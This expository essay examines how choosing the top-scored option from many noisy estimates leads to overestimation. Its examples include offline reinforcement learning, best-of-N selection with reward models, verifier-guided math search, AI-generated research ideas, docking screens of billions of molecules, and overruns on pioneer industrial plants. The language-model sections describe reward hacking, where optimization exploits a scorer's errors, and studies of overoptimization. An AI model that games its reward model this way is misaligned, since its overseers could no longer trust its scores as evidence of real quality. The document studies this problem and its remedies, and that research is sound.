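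NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulated sequence. It stops when disagreement exceeds the highest level in the record, and uses a value model to estimate all the reward after that point. Stopping earlier makes the agent rely more on the value model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value model's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five simulated steps and about 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter limit, which a tenth of the recorded actions exceeded, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent severely overestimated its future rewards.

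The best pessimistic methods still had higher average scores than NEUBAY on every group of tasks. The scores were close on the D4RL walking and running tasks, at 83.6 to 80.1, but were 64.9 to 28.8 across all the maze tasks. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of those gains were statistically significant.

How much caution helps seems to depend on the behaviour recorded in the dataset. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and moderately varied actions. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with fairly good but narrow behaviour. An agent loses little by staying close to competent behaviour, and a narrow dataset gives the models little basis for judging other actions. When the recorded behaviour is poor, the best actions may be ones that a pessimistic agent avoids.

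## Experiments with language models: choosing the highest-scored answer or idea

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can write many different answers to the same question. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, a separate scorer ranks them, and the user receives the top one. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Like the value models in offline learning, it is unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

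### Why more answers can lead to a worse choice

Suppose 1 answer in 10 is correct, and the scorer ranks correct answers above all wrong ones except a strange kind that never appeared in the training data. These strange answers make up 1 in 1,000 and get higher scores than anything else. The highest-scored of N answers is correct only if the N include at least one correct answer and no strange ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

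| Answers written | Chance that a strange answer is among them | Chance that the top answer is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 45 | 4% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

About 45 attempts almost always include a correct answer. More attempts than that mainly raise the chance of including a strange answer. The scorer is the same in every row. Testing it on 100 random answers would miss its flaw nine times in ten.

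In the simple normal model, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. If true quality falls as scores rise, this therefore suggests that the scorer makes some very large errors, or that its errors are worst among the answers it scores highest.

### The 2022 study of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They compared 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then chose answers by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of those answers.

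They measured how hard they were optimizing by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the selected answers differ from what the original model would normally write. An answer that outscores a fraction F of the original model's answers becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely to be used. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers, which works out as

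KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. It is 0 for one answer, 1.4 for ten, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are numbers fitted to the data for each scorer. The score starts at zero, the original model's average, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it is 0.83 for ten answers, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, and falls to 0.66 for 60,000. Choosing from 60,000 answers would then give a worse result than choosing from ten. The researchers had settled on the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000.

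Proxy scorers gave better results when they were larger or had more training data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter model didn't change the gap between proxy and gold scores much. The gold score also rose and then fell when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the writing model towards high proxy scores, although the curve had a slightly different shape.

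For independent noise, Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage weight as in the charity simulation, so such noise can't explain why true quality eventually falls. They expect the fall to come mostly from answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The experiment directly shows overestimation. It also shows a loss past the peak, where choosing from fewer answers would have given a better one. It gives weaker support to the claim that selection favors unfamiliar answers, because the researchers didn't measure how unfamiliar the winning answers were, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a decline. The gold scorer was itself a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. If it did, the experiment would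 understate the problem.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so a bias toward long answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

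### Less greedy selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows mathematically that best-of-N can perform as well as any method if N is well chosen and the original model is likely enough to write good answers, but that with a large N it suffers from "reward hacking", the exploitation of a scorer's mistakes. The paper proposes a pessimistic alternative that accepts or rejects answers partly by chance, depending on their scores, and proves that its performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

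The example with strange answers shows why some restraint can help. If the program writes a very large number of answers and picks at random from the top 2 percent, strange answers make up 5 percent of that group. The chosen answer is therefore correct 95 percent of the time, however many more answers the program writes. But if the strange answers were brilliant instead of wrong, the same rule would miss them 95 percent of the time.

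*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by win rate, or how often the chosen answer beats a competing one. Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking by this standard. The paper offers a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking but, by its own account, may be too conservative in practice. The theorems concern how good the chosen answer is, and don't establish that real scorers favour the answers they score least reliably.

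### Scorers that share their mistakes

Another safeguard is to train several scorers and use their average or lowest score. The more similar their errors are, the less this helps. If five scorers each have an error spread of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has an error spread of 0.45. If the correlation between any two scorers' errors is 0.5, the spread is 0.77, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.71.

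Taking the lowest score also works best when the scorers make different mistakes. If each of five scorers overrated a different kind of strange answer, hardly any strange answer would get a high score from all five. But if all five overrated the same half of the strange answers in the example, the chance of a correct top answer at N = 1,000 would rise only from 37 to 61 percent, and it would still fall towards zero as N grew.

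Gao and colleagues mention that reward models are substantially correlated with each other, so an ensemble of them may have the same weakness as the disagreement penalties used in planning.

### Verifier-guided search in mathematics

Mathematical problems have answers that a program can check, so researchers don't need another model to judge whether an answer is correct. They often use a scorer, called a verifier, to guide a solution while the language model is still writing it. The model proposes several next steps, the verifier ranks the partial solutions, and the model continues only the best ones. For example, it might keep 8 out of 64 and continue each in 8 ways.

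*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares this kind of search with repeated sampling, in which the model independently writes the same number of complete solutions and the program discards none. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage measures whether a method keeps a correct solution, but not whether that solution would be chosen at the end.

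They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. An outcome verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and a step verifier judged whether each step was correct. On GSM8K, search with the step verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one solution. By the time each produced 16, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at four solutions.

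The table shows how many percentage points of coverage search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. For the last two rows, the researchers left one level out of training and then tested on it.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
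| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search lost at every level. The outcome verifier's losses grew steadily with difficulty, but the step verifier's were slightly smaller at level 5 than at levels 3 and 4. Leaving a level out of training increased the outcome verifier's losses by 6.5 and 8.9 points and the step verifier's by 2.3 and 1.3. The model writing the solutions also wasn't trained on the omitted problems, so the verifier's unfamiliarity with them may not explain the whole difference.

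Yu and colleagues traced most failures of search with the outcome verifier to the selection of partial solutions. They had the language model complete each partial solution several times and counted it as promising if the model ever reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failures, depending on the model and the problems, the model had produced one or more promising partial solutions at some step and the program had dropped all of them. This was most common when few of the candidates were promising.

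The program kept a promising partial solution more often when it relied less on the verifier, choosing at random with better odds for higher scores. The improvement was at most 2 percentage points on GSM8K but 5 to 12 on the levels left out of training. The researchers measured these gains for single selection steps and didn't report how much the gains would add to final coverage. They also didn't test whether larger verifiers would avoid the problem.

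In these experiments, relying on an imperfect scorer hurt performance, and the loss tended to be larger on unfamiliar problems. But the experiments recorded which correct solutions the search discarded, not whether the solutions it kept were the least understood. A verifier that scored unfamiliar partial solutions too low would also cause the search to discard correct ones.

### Using uncertainty to guide the search

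In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) attribute the flaws of guided search to value models that become less reliable on unfamiliar reasoning. They propose a value model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and a selection rule that uses those estimates. Such a rule can't correct a wrong score if the estimated uncertainty is low.

In principle, a search could use uncertainty either to reject candidates or to keep them. Pessimistic methods make sense for best-of-N because it produces one final answer, so a misjudged answer at the top does harm. A search that keeps eight partial solutions is more like drawing up a shortlist, where an uncertain candidate that might be very good can deserve a place.

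Two other papers tested methods that share the name Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, and they reached different conclusions. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated uncertainty by running the scorer repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off, which works like an ensemble but takes less computation. They found that step scorers are unreliable on reasoning unlike their training data. In their theoretical model, total losses grow at a constant rate under ordinary search but more and more slowly under a search that accounts for uncertainty. They report that their method reduces the harm from unfamiliar reasoning.

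*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a different method that trains a second model to predict where the scorer is unreliable, then explores those places more thoroughly. The second model did well on new examples similar to its training data, but it didn't improve the search. The method matched standard search with ordinary instruction-following models and did worse with reasoning models, where the gap grew as the search used more computing power. The paper suggests that the search reaches states so unfamiliar that both the scorer and the second model fail there.

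Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the over-selection claim, because the paper describes search as reaching out-of-distribution states that the scorer wrongly rates highly. It also suggests that a large search may lead to places where the error spread is underestimated.

Guided search sometimes works, however. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million examples of reasoning. Using it to guide DeepSeek's models improved their performance. With that much relevant training data, fewer solutions are probably unfamiliar to the value model, so the search would find fewer scoring errors.

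### Research ideas before and after execution

Nobody can check a research idea against an answer key. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and compared these ideas with ones from a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. Seventy-nine expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people.

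For each of seven topics, the program used Claude to write 4,000 ideas, of which only about 5 percent, or roughly 200, were distinct. Claude then ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. When the researchers tested this ranking method on pairs of real conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, it identified the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time. The study used 49 of the top-ranked ideas, about seven per topic, or the top 3 to 4 percent of the distinct ideas. In another condition, one of the researchers chose 49 ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were also among the program's choices.

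Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. They also rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas. Each researcher chose topics they knew and was randomly assigned a human or AI idea from those topics. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the work. The p-values are from tests of whether scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas, corrected for testing several measures.

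| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.004 |

AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. The later differences weren't significant when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point. They were significant for everything except novelty when each review counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead and weaker evidence that they turned out worse than the human ones.

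Differences in how people carried out the ideas probably don't explain the result. People given AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. In six projects, all with AI ideas, participants used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human judges. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

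### Selection on noise or a general bias

The drop resembles the optimizer's curse, since the AI ideas were selected in a large search and then did worse than expected. But the reviewers hadn't chosen the ideas they scored. If the reviewers' errors had been unrelated to those of the program's ranker, the search would not have inflated the reviewers' scores, just as splitting the data from an A/B test gives a fair estimate of the winner's value.

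Selection could still have contributed if the ranker and the reviewers both scored ideas higher for some of the same misleading features. This is plausible because the researchers picked the ranker for how well it predicted which papers reviewers would accept. Ideas in the top 3.5 percent of a normal distribution average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the reviewers' errors had a spread of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the ranker's scores, the selected ideas would be overrated by 2.2 × 1.5 × 0.3, or about one point. The spread and correlation are invented, but a modest overlap like this could account for a drop as large as the one in novelty.

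The reviews offer more direct evidence of a general bias. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would succeed. One praised an idea as a likely paper if its experiments worked, while noting that the method might be ineffective. Afterward, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak experimental design and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had looked impressive partly because of ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge the results. Such optimism would raise the scores of many AI ideas even if the program had chosen among them at random.

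It is less clear that the ranker itself placed ideas higher for sounding novel. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews focus too little on novelty compared with experts' reviews. Ranking proposals in pairs is a different task from writing reviews, so this evidence makes a strong bias toward novelty only somewhat less likely.

The scores given before the work poorly predicted those given after it. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between excitement before and after was −0.32, which could easily be chance with 24 ideas. The other correlations, for both AI and human ideas, were between −0.09 and 0.21. A funder who ranked all 43 ideas by their initial scores would have tended to favour the AI ideas without getting better research, so the experiment supports the claim that choosing by score can over-select a class of options.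 But the AI ideas were favoured because their scores were too high on average, and the study doesn't show that reviewers' errors about them were more widely spread.

Both causes probably played a part, and the evidence for the general bias is stronger. Carrying out a random sample of the ideas the ranker passed over would help separate the two causes. If their scores fell as much between the two reviews as those of the top-ranked ideas, a general bias would be enough to explain the drop, and if they fell much less, selection would have to explain the rest. The answer might also differ for newer models or for research outside prompting, where a failed idea can take far more than a hundred hours.

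## Laboratory tests of top-scoring molecules from very large searches

Drug researchers can check a program's choices by making the molecules it ranked highest, mixing each one with the protein it should bind, and measuring whether it does. The ranking often comes from docking, in which a program fits each molecule into a pocket in a three-dimensional model of the protein. The program tries many positions and shapes of the molecule and scores the best fit. The score combines estimates of the electrical attraction and close contact between molecule and protein with a penalty for stripping away the water around the molecule.

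Docking has to be fast to screen very large libraries. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked over 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 (sigma-2) receptor, a protein of interest in cancer imaging and psychiatric disease. This took about 740,000 hours of computing, or roughly two seconds per molecule. At that speed, the scores can only be approximate. Most are somewhat wrong, and a few are so wrong that useless molecules get outstanding scores.

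### A thousand times more candidates

In 2016, researchers could choose from about 3.5 million molecules, nearly all in stock. Suppliers have since added make-on-demand libraries, which list molecules that nobody has made but that chemists could readily produce. Lyu and colleagues reported that these libraries had passed 29 billion molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* later put them at close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion others available but not individually listed. Most laboratories still test only dozens of molecules from each search.

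To find out how scores change with library size, Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They drew random subsets of different sizes, starting at 100,000 molecules, and looked at the 5,000 best scores in each. Above a million molecules, every tenfold increase in size improved these scores by about the same amount. Going from 100 million molecules to a billion therefore improved them about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, but required docking 900 million more molecules rather than 9 million more.

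The best score improved faster than the rest. When the researchers inspected the molecules at the very top, they found that these ranked high because of flaws in the scoring, not because they fit the receptor unusually well. For the D4 dopamine receptor, the program had bent molecules into strained shapes. For the σ2 receptor, it had given some too small a penalty for the loss of water and listed others as the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In the search of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98 percent of the top 100 were wrong tautomers. Below about the top 100,000, such artifacts almost disappeared.

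### How rare errors fill the top ranks

Lyu and colleagues explain this with an example in which 1 molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outranks every real binder. A library of a million molecules contains 10 such artifacts, which take up 10 of the top 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so a laboratory that tests the top 100 will test only artifacts.

As the library grows, the proportion of artifacts stays the same, but the laboratory still tests only 100 molecules, a shrinking fraction of the library. Larger libraries contain better real binders, but their scores rise slowly. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, the best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion is about 6.1. Heavy-tailed errors can produce an artifact with an error of ten standard deviations, which outscores both.

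As a remedy, they propose spreading the tests over a wider range of ranks. The laboratory would pick 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the rest of the top 1,000, and so on down to the top million. The table shows the calculation for their example.

| Molecules in library | Artifacts in library | Artifacts if testing the top 100 | Artifacts if spreading 100 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 2 |
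| 10 million | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 80 |

Spreading the tests over a range of ranks delays the problem but doesn't remove it, so the range would have to widen as libraries grow. In the researchers' simulations, where artifacts' scores varied, spreading the tests cut the artifacts' share in large libraries from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

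Flaws in the scoring formula are hard to find before a search, which makes them hard to fix. Researchers usually check beforehand that the program ranks known binders above decoys. One such check for the 5-HT2A serotonin receptor used 47 known binders and 2,050 decoys. If 1 molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set that small has about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one.

### Hit rates across the range of scores

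If errors dominated all the high scores, the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that bind) should fall among the best-scoring molecules. Laboratories have checked this by testing molecules with good, middling and poor scores. For the D4 and σ2 receptors, Lyu and colleagues describe a hit rate that rises as scores improve and then levels off. In the D4 tests, it was 22 to 26 percent in the best-scoring groups and zero in the worst. *Structures of the σ2 receptor enable docking for bioactive ligand discovery* (2021) reports that among 484 molecules tested from a search of 490 million, the hit rate fell steadily as scores got worse.

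Beyond a certain score, a higher-ranked molecule is no more likely to bind. A molecule ranked 500,000th may be about as likely to bind as one ranked 500th, so spreading tests across ranks can find about as many binders as testing only the top-ranked molecules.

None of these studies found that hit rates fell among the highest-scoring molecules. The top 100 could still be full of artifacts, because each range of scores in such a test can include a great many molecules. The top 1 percent of a library of 1.7 billion is 17 million molecules, and the worst artifacts are among the first 100,000. Chemists also inspect some candidates by eye and can discard the obviously strained ones. A hit-rate curve is therefore better evidence about high scorers in general than about the few molecules at the very top.

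### Larger libraries against smaller ones

The best comparison of library sizes uses AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that antibacterial drugs target. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares an earlier search of 99 million molecules with one of 1.7 billion. In the larger search, the hit rate doubled, the binders were stronger, and the researchers found fifty times as many, partly because they tested 1,521 molecules instead of 44. Hit rates and binding strength also improved steadily with the score.

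The blogger medchemash, in *Virtual screening. Validated*, gives hit rates of 22.4 percent for the larger search and 11.4 percent for the smaller. The smaller search had five hits among 44 molecules, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 24 percent, so some or all of the doubling could be luck. In the paper itself, hit rates stabilized only after several hundred molecules had been tested. Many published hit rates are therefore probably unreliable.

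*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar comparison between libraries of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. The larger library supplied about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and much stronger binders. Some of these binders also activated the receptor or suppressed its activity at low concentrations, while no hit from the smaller library measurably did either. But the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library and call that part of the study underpowered.

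Most of this evidence comes from one group of laboratories, which also develops the docking program DOCK. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) separately report that searches of very large libraries consistently produce higher hit rates and stronger binders. They add that researchers then have to sift through millions of potential hits to find a few worth making. But all ten searches they analysed were successful, and a laboratory whose top 100 molecules all failed would have less reason to publish.

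### Catching artifacts with a second score

A molecule that scores well because of a flaw in one scoring method may not score well under another. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tests this idea by rescoring top-ranked molecules with methods that work differently. Double Q-learning is similar in that it uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it.

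*Catching virtual cheaters* (Practical Fragments, 2024) describes how researchers first used a second scoring method, FACTS, to rescore more than 1,400 molecules they had already tested from the AmpC search of 1.7 billion. FACTS treats the effect of water differently from DOCK. When the researchers plotted the two scores against each other, most true binders clustered together, and 268 molecules lay outside the cluster. Of these, 262 were inactive, but nearly four in five of the high-ranking molecules tested in that search had failed anyway, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

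In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers used FACTS to flag suspicious molecules among 128 untested ones with very high docking scores, then made and tested all 128.

| FACTS result | Molecules tested | Active | Share active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as likely artifacts | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 | 57% |

If the flagged molecules had had the same hit rate as the others, about 22 of them would have been active. A laboratory that relied on docking scores alone would have used 39 of its 128 tests on inactive molecules.

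This experiment provides evidence of overestimation, over-selection and loss, because the researchers tested both flagged and unflagged molecules. The flagged molecules had very high scores but did not bind. They would not have been chosen if their true values had been known, and each took a place that could have gone to a molecule with a better than even chance of binding. Even so, 40 percent of all 128 molecules were active, so the original scores were still useful.

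More computing didn't always make the second method better. Practical Fragments reports that a slower way of modelling water identified at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 true binders. Another method, which estimates binding energy through detailed simulation, identified 37 artifacts and flagged no true binders. That was about as good as FACTS, which needs less computing. Across nine other targets, FACTS marked between 7 and 19 percent of the top-ranked molecules as outliers, and for three of those targets the outliers included one strong binder each.

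Rescoring can't catch an error that both methods share. If a library file lists a molecule as the wrong tautomer, for example, both methods could start from that mistake. Rescoring also does little about ordinary errors. Lyu and colleagues stress that spreading tests and rescoring are aimed only at artifacts, not at the far more numerous molecules whose scores are moderately too good.

### Unfamiliar molecules and learned scores

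The artifacts are a class of molecules that get inaccurate scores, but they aren't necessarily the most novel molecules. Lyu and colleagues compared the libraries with drugs, natural products and substances found in living things. About 1 in 240 in-stock molecules was nearly identical to one of these, compared with about 1 in 4.5 million in the make-on-demand library. In five large searches, the molecules that chemists tested were hardly more similar to these substances than random molecules would be. The molecules that bound were about as dissimilar to them as those that didn't.

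This is evidence against assuming that novel molecules have large scoring errors. Docking scores a molecule by approximate physics, so a new molecule need not be harder to score than a well-known one. Programs that learn from known examples may do worse on new ones, but test results are mixed. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a molecule sits in a protein, was about as accurate for molecules unlike its training examples as for similar ones in tests on a coronavirus protein called Mac1. Other tests of these programs have found that similarity to the training data improves accuracy.

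Boltz-2, a related program, also predicts how strongly a molecule binds. For 202 molecules measured against Mac1, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 15, and most were too strong. Using the average measured strength as the prediction for every molecule would have given a typical error of a factor of about 5. Boltz-2 still ranked the molecules better than docking did, and a simple linear correction reduced its typical error to a factor of 3.5.

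Boltz-2 had no consistent advantage over docking on the less familiar molecules from the large docking searches. Given a random binder and a random non-binder for the σ2 receptor, Boltz-2 scored the binder better 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for docking. For AmpC, the rates were 68 percent for Boltz-2 and 77 percent for docking, and for the D4 receptor both were about 71 percent. A learned score can therefore be useful on unfamiliar molecules, but its accuracy on one protein does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

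### Molecules nobody tested

Laboratory tests supply real outcomes, which the experiments with reward models lacked. But the tests measure binding, which is only part of what makes a drug useful, and they cover a tiny fraction of the options, about 1 molecule in every 1.1 million in the larger AmpC search. Chemists also can't always make the chosen molecules. In the earlier AmpC search they made 44 of 51, so nobody knows whether the other seven would have bound.

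The largest gap in the evidence concerns molecules with poor scores, which laboratories have little reason to make. Some of them may bind well, because a scoring flaw can make a molecule look worse as easily as better. In the D4 tests, none of about 100 molecules in the three worst-scoring groups bound the receptor, but the true hit rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would mean a million missed binders in every 100 million low-scoring molecules.

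## Project records: cost overruns on first-of-a-kind projects

Records of large projects cover almost only approved projects, because nobody builds a rejected refinery just to check the decision, whereas a laboratory can make a few low-scoring molecules to check its ranking. In these records, costs tend to exceed estimates, especially on first-of-a-kind projects, whose main technology nobody has built commercially or at that scale before. Choosing projects by noisy estimates would produce this pattern, but so would optimism, deliberate understatement of costs, or ignorance of what a new technology will require.

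### An approval threshold

Suppose a firm considers many projects, each with a true cost of 100. Its estimates are right on average, and it approves a project if the estimate is below 100. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the estimates for approved projects average 92, so these projects overrun by about 9 percent. With a standard deviation of 40, the approved estimates average 68 and the overrun is about 47 percent. The estimates for rejected projects average 108 and 132 in the two cases, so they are too high by as much as the approved estimates are too low.

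The firm approves half of each kind of project, so the larger overrun doesn't mean that it builds too many poorly understood ones. The share it approves depends on the highest cost estimate it will accept, and that limit should depend on what a project is worth to the firm.

| Highest estimate accepted | Error spread | Share approved | Average approved estimate | Overrun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
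| 120 | 10 | 98% | 99 | 1% |
| 120 | 40 | 69% | 80 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 92 | 9% |
| 100 | 40 | 50% | 68 | 47% |
| 80 | 10 | 2% | 76 | 31% |
| 80 | 40 | 31% | 54 | 84% |

If each project is worth only 80, the firm should build none of them, but it builds 2 percent of the well-understood projects and 31 percent of the poorly understood ones, losing 20 on each. If each project is worth 120, the firm should build them all, but it rejects 31 percent of the poorly understood ones, which puts them at a disadvantage. The poorly understood projects overrun more at every threshold. A large overrun therefore does not show whether the firm builds too many such projects, too few, or the right number.

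### Quirk and Terasawa's explanation

By the early 1980s, economists had written a great deal about overruns on defence contracts and mostly blamed weak incentives, since the government often bought from a single supplier and agreed to cover its costs. Quirk and Terasawa (1984), in *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, pointed out that overruns were almost as large and common on private first-of-a-kind projects. Uncertainty about a new technology could explain why the estimates for such projects were unreliable, but not why they were usually too low.

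In *Sample Selection and Cost Underestimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986), Quirk and Terasawa set incentives aside and consider a profit-seeking firm whose cost estimates are unbiased. The firm rejects or abandons some projects because their estimates make them look too expensive. Quirk and Terasawa show that the projects it builds will tend to cost more than estimated, and that this apparent bias increases with the riskiness of the project. Both results require a monotonicity condition, broadly that one quantity always moves in the same direction as another, and the result about risk requires a stronger version.

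Uncertain estimates don't cause an overall overrun if they are right on average and the firm builds every project. Suppose that projects costing 100 are equally likely to be estimated at 50 or 150, and that the firm accepts any estimate below 200. It builds them all, the estimates average 100, and there is no overall overrun. Now suppose that another class of projects also costs 100 but has less uncertain estimates, equally likely to be 90 or 110. If the firm accepts only estimates below 100, it builds the half estimated at 90 and overruns by 11 percent.

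The 1984 paper also identifies a bias that does not come from selection. In bottom-up estimation, estimators add up the costs of a project's parts. Quirk and Terasawa call this the most accurate method, but argue that its estimates are too low because they leave out the value of information. This bias increases with uncertainty only under rather stringent conditions. It would affect rejected projects too, so Quirk and Terasawa did not think that real estimates were unbiased, even though they proposed the selection explanation.

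### RAND's study of pioneer plants

Some of the best early records come from a study of chemical and energy plants that the RAND Corporation did for the US Department of Energy. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data on 44 plants from 34 companies. The plants cost $7.5 billion in total, in 1980 dollars, and most used some new technology. Forty had records complete enough for the cost analysis.

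The researchers tried to exclude overruns that an estimator could not have prevented. They adjusted for inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations, and decisions to change a plant's size or products. Costs still repeatedly exceeded the estimates. Three factors accounted for most of the differences between plants: how far the technology departed from that of earlier plants, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. The researchers were surprised that new regulations were not a main cause, because regulation had changed rapidly in the 1970s, but estimators had mostly anticipated the changes.

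More than half of the plants also missed their production targets in the second six months after start-up, when most had finished their initial repairs and testing. Companies therefore tended to overestimate the benefits of these projects as well as underestimate their costs.

The companies' own procedures gave them several chances to select among projects. During research and development, they screened projects using rough estimates that they expected to be within 30 to 40 percent of the final cost. A process that looked too expensive might stay in research while designers looked for something cheaper. Companies made another estimate before paying for a full design, and often another when the design was about a third complete. A project that reached construction had usually passed several of these reviews.

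Merrow and colleagues have a different explanation for the low estimates. Engineers designing a new kind of plant fail to foresee some of its problems, and solving them nearly always adds to the cost. The plant may need another unit to remove impurities, for example, or more expensive materials to resist corrosion. Suppose a design costs 80 if nothing goes wrong, and each of five possible problems has a 40 percent chance of adding 10. The plant will cost 100 on average, but an estimator who prices only what is in the design will say 80 every time, whether or not the company builds it.

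This kind of error can occur even when estimators are neither optimistic by temperament nor dishonest. But having little information also gives them room to be optimistic. Estimates for an imaginary site, which the researchers call "Anytown, U.S.A.", tended to be lower than those for any real one. An estimator has to price a specified pump reasonably, but can make a favourable assumption if nobody has specified the pump.

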